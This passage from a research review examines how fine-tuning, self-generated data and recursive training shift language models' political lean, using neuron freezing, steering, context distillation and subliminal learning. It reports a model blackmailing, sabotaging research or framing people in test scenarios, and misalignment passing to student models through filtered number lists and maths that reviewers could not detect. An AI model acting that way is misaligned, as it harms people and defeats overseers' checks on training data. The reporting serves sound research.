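$$S_i(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

A neuron with an activation of 0.2 in the left-leaning version and 0.8 in the right-leaning one at every token would score 0.6.

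The team listed the top 5% of neurons for each of the six topics. They called the neurons that appeared on all six lists "general political neurons" and the rest of each list "topic-specific". The general ones made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so about 87% of each list was the same for every topic. Most of these neurons were in the layers nearest the output.

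Some of the general neurons, those on all six lists, may have nothing to do with politics, because neurons that react strongly to any fine-tuning would also appear on every list. Comparing two versions of a model that differ only in tone would show how many of them are specifically political. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, since it includes neurons that appeared on five of the six lists.

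Next, the team tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning model and inserted them into the original model as it wrote, leaving its other activations unchanged. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer left or right. Inserting the general neurons' activations shifted the original model's answers to the right on all the topics. Inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly shifted answers on the matching topic, with small shifts on other topics that the team attributes to overlap between topics. The pattern was similar in all four models and on two political questionnaires.

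The last experiment tried to prevent the spread. During training on right-leaning answers, the team froze the general neurons by blocking updates to their weights, and let the rest of the model learn as usual. They called this method InhibitFT. They measured cross-topic spread as the typical size of the shift on the other five topics:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_{\text{tuned}}(t_i) - S_{\text{original}}(t_i)\right)^2}$$

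Here $t_j$ is the training topic, and $S$ is now the bias score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). As a control, they froze the same way a set of neurons chosen at random. Averaging their published results over the six training topics gives these values of $R$:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
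| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%. That figure seems to be the absolute fall in $R$, which is close to 0.2 in three of the four models. The relative reduction is between 33% and 40%. The models still shifted on the training topic, and their scores on automatic checks of grammar and relevance changed little.

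The benefit of freezing the neurons depended heavily on the training topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing them halved the spread from training on crime (0.85 to 0.43) but barely reduced the spread from training on science (0.55 to 0.51).

When the team froze more neurons, widening the lists from 5% to 25%, the spread from the crime data rose again to 0.70. The team says this is because the wider lists separate general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the wider lists should still contain the neurons whose freezing had reduced the spread before. Perhaps freezing so many neurons also blocked the narrow changes, so training had to alter other shared parts of the model.

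This result is the most direct evidence that shared components carry some of the political spread. It also shows that fine-tuning can produce a narrower change than it ordinarily does, even if training does not find that solution unaided. But around two thirds of the spread remained after freezing. Part of that could still pass through the frozen neurons, because training could change the signals they receive from the rest of the network. The experiment also tested only right-leaning data, and GPT-4o-mini had no neutral label to choose.

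### Directions for ideology

Opinions on different topics might also share a direction, a pattern spread across many activations. If each activation is a coordinate, a piece of text is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear direction for ideology is a line through that space along which liberal and conservative texts tend to separate.

To find such a line, Tianyi Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, followed a method developed by Kim and colleagues. It relies on DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists estimate from legislators' roll-call votes. Legislators who usually vote together get similar scores, and higher scores are more conservative. The method records a model's activations as it simulates members of Congress, then trains a probe, a simple formula that predicts each member's score from the activations:

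$$\hat{y} = \theta^\top x$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations from one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score, and $\theta$ is the list of weights that the probe learns. The weights also give the direction in which activations become more conservative. To steer the model, Tianyi Zhang added a multiple of them to the activations at every step of writing:

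$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the usual variation in that head's activations. A positive $\alpha$ should push the model to the right and a negative one to the left. The study applied this steering to the 8 to 96 heads whose probes best predicted the scores, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the first task, the models labeled 240 policy statements as liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 7B to the left made it label most of them conservative, and steering it to the right made it label most liberal, as if it were judging them from its new position. Qwen2.5 7B mostly did the same. Llama 3.1 8B mostly did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when steered left.

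Steering also affected rewriting, which the study tested only on Llama-2. When asked to make the same statements neutral, the model produced more left-leaning versions when steered left and more right-leaning ones when steered right. The right-leaning versions were often less coherent.

Steering hardly changed simulated voting. When a prompt asked whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. For a conservative voter, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen2.5 barely moved, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right. Tianyi Zhang suggests that voting may depend on different internal directions from political language. The question is also partly factual, so a model's own lean can change while it still correctly predicts how liberals vote.

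Tam found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Steering the model along this direction reversed its position on Medicare for All, a public health insurance proposal. It also changed some answers with no explicit political content. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice about buying a car or heating a home did not change in any political direction.

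These are only a handful of examples, but they resemble the fine-tuning results of Graham and colleagues, whose economics models shifted on holidays and food but barely changed on hobbies. A direction that affects only culturally loaded questions could produce this pattern without the model adopting a complete persona.

However, a single direction doesn't contain all of a model's politics. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model's description of Bernie Sanders became neutral, but the model still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam's direction also appears to combine narrower features. One responded to Republican complaints about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic language about voting rights.

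In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues found separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. The directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 in an early layer of Llama 3 8B and −0.17 in a late layer. Partly separate directions could help explain why fine-tuning on one topic shifts a model's positions on some other topics much more than on the rest.

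The steering experiments show that changing shared activations is enough to move answers on many topics, but not that fine-tuning makes the same change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues come closer to showing that it does, because they inserted activations from fine-tuned models.

### Has the model lost its caution?

Developers train chat models to hedge and to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken these habits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even small amounts of benign data can make a model less likely to refuse. If political fine-tuning did nothing but weaken these habits, it would only reveal opinions the model already had but rarely expressed.

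Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a GPT-4o model that had never had safety training. The model had little caution to lose, but training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. A narrow dataset can therefore have a broad effect without reducing a model's caution. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones.

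A second test compares the tuned model with its base model. If fine-tuning only removed the training added after the base model, the two should behave similarly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared how harmless the two models' answers were, question by question, and found an average correlation of about 0.3 on two large sets of questions. The models were somewhat alike, but the tuned model was far from having reverted to the base model.

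Other results suggest that a loss of caution contributes to the spread. The same team trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum, choosing human-written text to avoid subliminal learning, which *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* demonstrated with number sequences. The forum's most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Wang and colleagues also found that benign human-written data made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after a few training steps. Training on text that differs from a model's usual way of writing may make the model less cautious, whatever the text is about. This would fit the results of Graham and colleagues, whose economics models gave far fewer extreme answers when the training data used an assistant's tone.

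### Observations that separate the explanations

The clearest evidence against lost caution as the cause of the change in lean is that left- and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions. Suppose that each shift consists of a common effect of fine-tuning, $c$, and an effect of the slant, $s$, which is equally strong on both sides:

$$\Delta_{\text{left}} = c + s, \qquad \Delta_{\text{right}} = c - s$$

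The average shifts that Graham and colleagues found, +0.17 and −0.19, give $c$ = −0.01 and $s$ = 0.18, so almost all of the shift in lean depends on which side the answers took. The balanced data moved the model about 0.05 to the right, which suggests a somewhat larger but still small common effect.

However, if a model becomes less cautious, some of its answers may move left and others right, and these changes can cancel out in the average. Judging by the extremity scores, this probably happened. On prompts that invited hard-right views, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 in the right-leaning economics model, but also to 0.17 in the left-leaning one. The right-leaning model also became more extreme on prompts that invited hard-left views. Reduced caution, or a greater willingness to follow the user's lead, can explain much of this increase in extremity but very little of the shift in lean.

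The stable answers about hobbies are evidence against a general side effect of training. They are not evidence against lost caution, because answering a question about jigsaw puzzles takes no caution, so losing it wouldn't change the answer.

It is harder to separate the persona explanation from the shared-component explanation, because a persona must itself depend on components inside the model. The two differ mainly in which opinions should shift together. Graham and colleagues trained a model on a classical-music snob's answers, and it gave right-leaning answers about race science and transgender people but left-leaning ones about the environment. This supports the persona explanation, because a single left-right direction would have moved all the answers the same way.

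Choices about physical directions suggest that the shift spreads through components shared between topics. Models trained on right-leaning data preferred starboard to port and stirring clockwise to stirring anticlockwise. Conservatives have no obvious reason for the second preference, but a model may represent the political and physical senses of "right" in overlapping ways.

The shift in lean probably comes mostly from shared representations, some of which group opinions by the kind of person who tends to hold them. A useful test would be to freeze the general political neurons and then train on the music snob's answers. If the mixed pattern still appeared, those neurons would not be the ones that encode the persona.

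## Training on text written by a model

Models wrote much of the training data in the experiments described so far. GPT-4 wrote the partisan answers that Chen and colleagues used, and Van Mulders and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on Flemish party answers that it had written itself. Commercial developers work in a similar way. Feng, Springer and colleagues observe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that language models now write and filter training data for other models, label which answers are better and judge the results.

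Companies seldom disclose how much of their fine-tuning text is written by models, but most of it probably is, because such text is easier to produce and revise. In 2022 OpenAI needed about 40 contractors to write and rank the answers that turned GPT-3 into an assistant. A model can write that many answers on request, in any tone, and a developer who dislikes them can change the instruction and generate the whole set again.

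In the simplest arrangement, a stronger model writes answers and a weaker one learns to reproduce them. The weaker model can pick up an unintended political lean in the process. The Alpaca dataset is a likely example. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote its 52,000 general-purpose answers, and Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions this model expressed were closer to those of liberals than to those of very conservative people. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Alpaca alone, it moved left.

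Context distillation needs only one model. The model follows an instruction while it writes the examples, and the developer then trains it on those examples with the instruction removed. Constitutional training adds a written set of principles, which the model uses to draft, grade or rewrite its own answers. Developers often combine these methods.

### Context distillation

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that favours free markets. The developer tells the model in its prompt to favour them and has it answer a few thousand questions. The developer then deletes the instruction from every transcript and fine-tunes the original model on the questions and answers. The loss is highest where the model's ordinary answer differs most from the one it gave under the instruction, so training reduces that difference. Afterwards, even without the instruction in its prompt, the model answers roughly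 as if the instruction were there.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They had written 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. With these in its prompt, a base model behaved like an assistant, but the conversations took up space and computing power every time. The team therefore trained the model to behave as though they were always present, using the loss

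$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the text in the prompt, $X$ is any text that might follow, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose that with the free-market instruction, the model opens its answer on the minimum wage with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10%, and that without the instruction it opens with "No" 30% of the time and "Yes" 70%. The divergence is 0.79. If training moves the uninstructed model to 80% "No" and 20% "Yes", the divergence falls to 0.04.

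Training on the instruction text itself would have a different effect from context distillation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning on the list doesn't teach a model to begin a new text with 64. Similarly, training on a party manifesto makes a model better at writing manifestos, while context distillation trains it on the answers it would give with the manifesto in its prompt.

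Little was lost in distillation, as contractors preferred the model with the conversations in its prompt to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) showed in *Learning by Distilling Context* that a developer can later overwrite the old instructions by repeating the procedure with new ones.

A later version has the student write the answers. In the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student answers a question without seeing the instruction. A teacher that does see it, often a copy of the same model, then supplies its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer:

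$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(s_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers that the student writes. This loss swaps the student's and the teacher's distributions in the earlier loss, so it mainly penalises the student for saying things the teacher would not, rather than for leaving out things the teacher would say. With a political instruction, it would directly discourage the neutral answers that a half-trained model tends to return to, much as DPO does.

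Distilling an instruction into a model can work better than putting it in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.4% of a set of medical questions correctly without an instruction, 72.2% with one in its prompt and 76.7% with one distilled into it. The distilled model had trained on similar questions, which may explain why it outperformed the prompted one. The team tested medical and safety instructions, not political ones.

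Anthropic's current safety training includes a form of context distillation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, which it did 22% of the time in fictional test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had the model write its answers under an extra instruction about openness and respect for rules, and removed the instruction before training. With the best wording of the instruction, the rate fell to about 3%.

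In both datasets the model made the right choice every time. The instructed answers more often included reasoning about why it was right, and the student evidently learned from that reasoning. If political training data works the same way, someone checking only the conclusions in a dataset could miss much of what a model would learn from it.

Training can also have a larger effect than a prompt visibly does. The right-leaning economics answers that Graham and colleagues used moved GPT-4.1 far more on other topics through training than through a prompt. The comparison is indirect because GPT-4.1 did not write those answers while following an instruction.

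### Constitutional and character training

A constitution, in this sense, is a document that describes how a model should behave. Character training uses a constitution that describes a personality. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how the company first did this, with Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits as sentences in the first person. Claude then wrote user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several answers to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings and used it to reward Claude for answers that fitted.

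People chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour, but they did not write or rank the answers. After training, the model showed the listed traits even without the list. The procedure would work much the same way for a partisan trait, although safety training might make a model less likely to write the examples.

Some of the traits are political. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several that the company has used since early 2024. One has Claude try to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another has it acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside more progressive views. A third has it discuss perspectives on abortion, gun control and immigration without offering its own opinion.

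Anthropic chose these traits to describe a manner of answering. In the 2024 account, it rejected training Claude to hold "middle" views, because centrism is also a single political view. It also rejected training Claude to say it has no opinions, because models do acquire biases and such a claim would make them seem more objective than they are. Keeping an opinion private is different from denying that one exists, but a user who sees only a balanced answer can't easily tell which is happening.

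The constitution has since grown from a list of principles into a long document that explains the reasons for them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data: texts that teach the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. All of these can be used to train future versions of Claude, so how one model interprets the document can influence later ones.

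Kutasov and colleagues describe one such dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. They divided the constitution into sections and had Claude draft a scenario and a user's message for each. Claude then improved the message and wrote a first answer, which it was instructed to base on the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section.

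Training on the finished dataset cut the rate of misbehaviour in the test scenarios to about 1%. The rate was 2% when the team skipped improving the messages and 19% when it skipped the final rewriting, only slightly below the original model's 22%. The instruction alone therefore did little, and nearly all the benefit came from revising each answer against the text. For political traits, this would give whoever wrote the relevant section of the text a great deal of influence.

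A model can apparently learn a good deal about a new character without fully adopting it. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think?" The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Outside researchers can study the process in open models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personalities, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each personality. A stronger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, used the statements to answer a set of prompts in character, and the student model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to make the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers and less likely to produce its own.

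In the next stage, the student generated its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, in forms such as an encyclopedia article about itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts, which added details that were not in the original statements. For example, a relaxed version of Llama reinterpreted its name as an acronym beginning with "Low-key".

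Maiya and colleagues measured the change by having the models choose between pairs of traits and ranking about 150 traits by how often each model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so different models had converged on the same characters. Prompts designed to break a model's personality also worked less reliably on the trained models than on models that only had a system prompt. None of the 11 personalities was political, but a partisan character made in this way might be similarly hard for a user to dislodge.

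### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can learn a trait that its training text does not show. They took two copies of the same model and told one of them, the teacher, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. It named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

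This is context distillation with the relevant content removed from the training data. Cloud and colleagues use the term "subliminal learning" for the passing of a trait from teacher to student through data with no visible connection to that trait. Students also picked up preferences for other animals and for trees, and preferences that the teacher had acquired through fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Traits also passed through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems.

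To check whether the filter had missed anything, the researchers read many examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models used for the same search found none either. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the student became misaligned even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another, they kept only a misaligned teacher's correct and harmless-looking maths solutions, and the student still became misaligned, while the control models did not.

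Lists of numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. This is the best evidence against hidden meanings in the lists, because a different model should also have been able to learn from a subtle reference to owls.

### Why the student drifts toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In simplified form, the argument begins with a teacher and a student that share the same weights. A small training step then gives the teacher its trait and changes its weights by $\delta_T$. Let $J$ record how much each weight affects the model's output on number lists. The teacher's output on those lists has changed by about $J\delta_T$, and a small step to imitate it changes the student's weights by

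$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Since moving along $\delta_T$ lowered the teacher's loss on text about owls, the student's loss on that text also falls or stays the same. The argument holds for any training text, even if it is unrelated to owls.

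Suppose the teacher and student each have only two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raised its first weight by 3 and its second by 1. Suppose also that only the first weight affects the number lists. Training the student on the teacher's lists then raises the student's first weight. Because that weight also contributes to the preference for owls, the student acquires part of the preference.

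The argument depends on the two models starting from the same weights. If a model starts from different weights, the adjustment that lets it reproduce the numbers has no particular connection to owls.

The theorem covers one small training step and assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities with nothing filtered out, whereas the experiments used many steps and filtered samples of text. The theorem also allows the student's movement toward the teacher to be almost zero. Readers discussed these limits with the researchers online, and one of the researchers conceded that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results.

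Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether meaning plays any part in the transfer. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should blur such associations and weaken any transfer that depends on them. But when the same noisy model served as both teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental connections within the model therefore seem to carry much of the signal, which would explain why the trait usually doesn't transfer to a different model.

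Transfer does not always require a shared base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of animal preferences between different base models. They also review research in which favourable sentiment toward political figures passed between different models through text that did not mention those figures.

### Divergence tokens and LoRA

Researchers disagree about what in the data carries the trait. One early proposal was that raising the probability of "owl" unavoidably raises the probability of certain numbers, which then appear more often in the lists. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* disputes this and attributes the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare points in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When the researchers excluded those tokens from the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that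 small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the transfer.

This finding is compatible with the theorem, because the student can learn about the trait only from places where it changes the teacher's output. It doesn't explain why a preference for owls changes those particular numbers, which Hadley and Gultepe attribute to accident.

Researchers dispute whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model instead of its existing weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of these matrices, which limits how complex a change to the model can be. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

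Feng and colleagues disagree, pointing out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each update) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a strong preference for cats, a student with rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

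Subliminal learning can therefore occur without LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that training favours simple changes when it can alter the model only slightly or has many different examples to fit. Their main results show each setting at the learning rate with the strongest transfer, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

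Another of the findings of Nief and colleagues still stands. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, with one of three system prompts in place, and then tested it under all three. At rank 8, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
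| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| One naming ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The model mentioned wolves in almost every answer under one prompt but hardly ever under another. Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the prompt used in training, so their results don't show whether changing the prompt has this effect. If a political lean also depended on the prompt, a test under the wrong system prompt would miss it.

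Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned their training settings for each model, raised Llama's preference for the target animal to almost 100%. The effect is real, but it is sensitive to details that most developers wouldn't think to report.

### From animals to ideologies

The transfer of animal preferences is weak evidence about whether ideologies transfer. A favourite animal is a one-word answer to one question, whereas a political lean consists of many opinions, which extensive training has already shaped and which a model has to apply to questions it has not seen. Misalignment is a closer comparison because it also affects many kinds of answers, and models did pick it up from training on numbers. But Cloud and colleagues mention in the online discussion that they could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth, so broad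 traits do not always transfer.

It is also unclear whether a student learns its teacher's attitude to something or only learns to mention it more often. A reader who repeated the owl experiment with GPT-4.1 nano found that the student named the owl more often as its favourite animal, but also slightly more often as its least favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested this with teachers that hated something. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it, so the attitude did pass at least in part. But the students of hating teachers also gave the hated thing a higher probability than the original model had. The political equivalent would be a student that brings up immigration more often without clearly taking its teacher's side.

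A student model may pick up a slightly different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals and colours, then measured how much the probability of each alternative rose in the student. In 75.3% of cases, another answer, often a related one, rose more than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. A general political leaning might therefore transfer more easily than a position on a particular law, which would fit the evidence that opinions on different topics share parts of the model. This is a guess, because Zhao and Zhong tested no political traits.

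Researchers at Stanford tested whether opinions pass to a model through neutral conversations and found no reliable transfer. They used ratings of chatbot answers by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They kept only conversations without political or controversial subjects, about 600 pairs of answers per country, and used DPO to train one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's preferences. They then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with those of each country's public.

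If opinions had passed through the ratings, each copy should have matched its own country best. The American and British copies were slightly closer to their own publics than to the others, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican copies were slightly further from theirs. None of the four differences was distinguishable from zero. All the copies matched American and British opinion best, whichever country's ratings they had learned from. Their styles were also hard to tell apart. A classifier distinguishing the American copy's writing from the British copy's was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

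This null result is some evidence against the worry that people who rate harmless answers unintentionally pass on their politics. It is less informative about subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues describe it, because the signal came from human raters, who share no weights with the model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer. The model was also tiny, the datasets were small, and nationality is a poor proxy for ideology, since each country has people on both the left and the right.

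When political training data are self-generated, the writer and the student are the same model or closely related models. A model that writes its own partisan examples may therefore pass on its lean through both their content and their hidden patterns. Maiya and colleagues cite this second effect, called subliminal learning, as one reason for having their models write about themselves. In the political experiments so far, the explicit content of the answers is enough to explain most of the shift. Hidden patterns matter more when a developer deletes the political answers from such a dataset and assumes that the rest is neutral.

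## Training repeatedly on a model's own output

A model trained on another model's text can pick up some of its political lean, then write the training data for a third model, and so on. Developers may do this deliberately, since models now write much of their fine-tuning data, or by accident, since the web contains more and more model-written text. If each model exaggerated the lean it inherited, a slight lean could become a large one. Such growth, in political lean or any other trait, is called amplification across cycles.

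### Ten generations of GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found amplification of political bias in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles from 2012 to 2018, with 506 each from outlets that the ratings organisation AllSides classed as left, centre and right. The resulting model, Generation 0, wrote 1,518 articles, which they used to train Generation 1, and they repeated this up to Generation 10.

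The models wrote these articles by continuing real ones. Each model received the title of a real article and then its text in blocks of 64 tokens, and continued every block with 64 tokens of its own. The team joined the continuations into a new article. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection then labelled the new article left, centre or right. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.92 on human-written articles it had not seen.

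| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 (real articles) | 53.7% |
| Generation 6 (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% real articles in every round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier training data kept | 42.7% |

The untuned model already wrote almost nine right-leaning articles for every left-leaning one. The right-leaning share rose until Generation 6 and then levelled off. The centre's share stayed near 35%, so almost all of the right's gain came from the left's share. In one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrants" in Generation 0, and by Generation 4 the text praised Trump as "a man of action".

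The text also got worse, a decline known as model collapse. By Generation 10, the same article mostly repeated the words "the president". The classifier was trained on fluent journalism, so its labels for such text are hard to trust. It labelled the Generation 4 version right-leaning with over 99% confidence, although that version repeated a few sentences and wrongly credited Barack Obama with an order barring travellers from seven majority-Muslim countries.

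### The proposed cause

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that collapse and amplification have different causes. Collapse comes from sampling error: unusual kinds of text drop out of a finite sample, and the next model never sees them. Sampling error can add to amplification too, but the main cause they propose is "bias projection", in which the change that best reduces the training loss also strengthens the existing bias. If $u$ is the direction of that bias in the model's weights, this happens when

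$$u^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} < 0$$

because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. This is closer to a description of amplification than an explanation, since it doesn't tell us why the two directions should coincide.

The team supports the idea with a simulation that replaces the language model with a simple curve. A biased curve with an average of 0.6 stands for pretraining, and balanced data with an average of 0.5 stand for the news articles. In each round, the researchers draw 100,000 samples from the latest curve, weight every sample by the probability that this curve gave it, and fit a new curve. The average drifts from 0.5 towards 0.6, and the curve gets narrower. But the weighting makes this inevitable, because after the first round it amounts to squaring the curve:

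$$f_{k+1}(x) \propto f_k(x)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities favours whatever is already most likely, so a 60–40 split becomes 69–31 after one round and 84–16 after two. Without the weights, the simulated curve did not move.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not weight examples like this, but the GPT-2 experiment had a similar feature. To make the results reproducible, the researchers had the model always write its most probable next token. If a model gives "illegal" a probability of 55% and "undocumented" 45%, it writes "illegal" every time, and the next model is never trained on the alternative. This could account for some of the rightward movement and much of the repetition. Repeating the experiment with randomly sampled text would show how much.

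Mixing in real articles, or keeping all the earlier training data, prevented collapse and held the right-leaning share below that of the untuned model. In a second experiment, which started from centrist articles only, the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, and mixing in real articles did not stop the increase. The researchers take this as evidence that amplification can happen without collapse. However, because the original articles were all centrist, the model was still moving closer to its human training data rather than past it.

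The researchers also looked for neurons whose weights changed in step with political lean or with text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked lean, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. That overlap is close to the 364 or so neurons that two unrelated groups of these sizes would share by chance, which fits the view that the changes in lean and quality are separate processes. It doesn't show that the neurons cause either change.

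### Senators' tweets

In a second political experiment, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) mostly found that repeated training weakened political lean instead of amplifying it. For *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, they sorted tweets by US senators into left and right and made five datasets, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a pool of human and model-written tweets, then added its output to the pool. An LLM judge scored the political lean.

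Neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, so output from the strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing datasets became milder over time. Output from the moderately left-wing dataset, however, moved further left, and output from the moderately right-wing one crossed to the left.

All these results would make sense if the models drifted towards the same point, slightly left of centre, wherever they started. That would fit the usual left lean of language models, though GPT-2 drifted right. The direction of drift seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies and on the human data, and a slight lean can shrink as well as grow.

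### When copying changes nothing

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) concluded that training models on their own output is mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it has little further effect. They used newer and larger models than GPT-2 and gave each model one of seven traits, none of them a political ideology: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, contempt for humanity, and pessimism about Nvidia shares.

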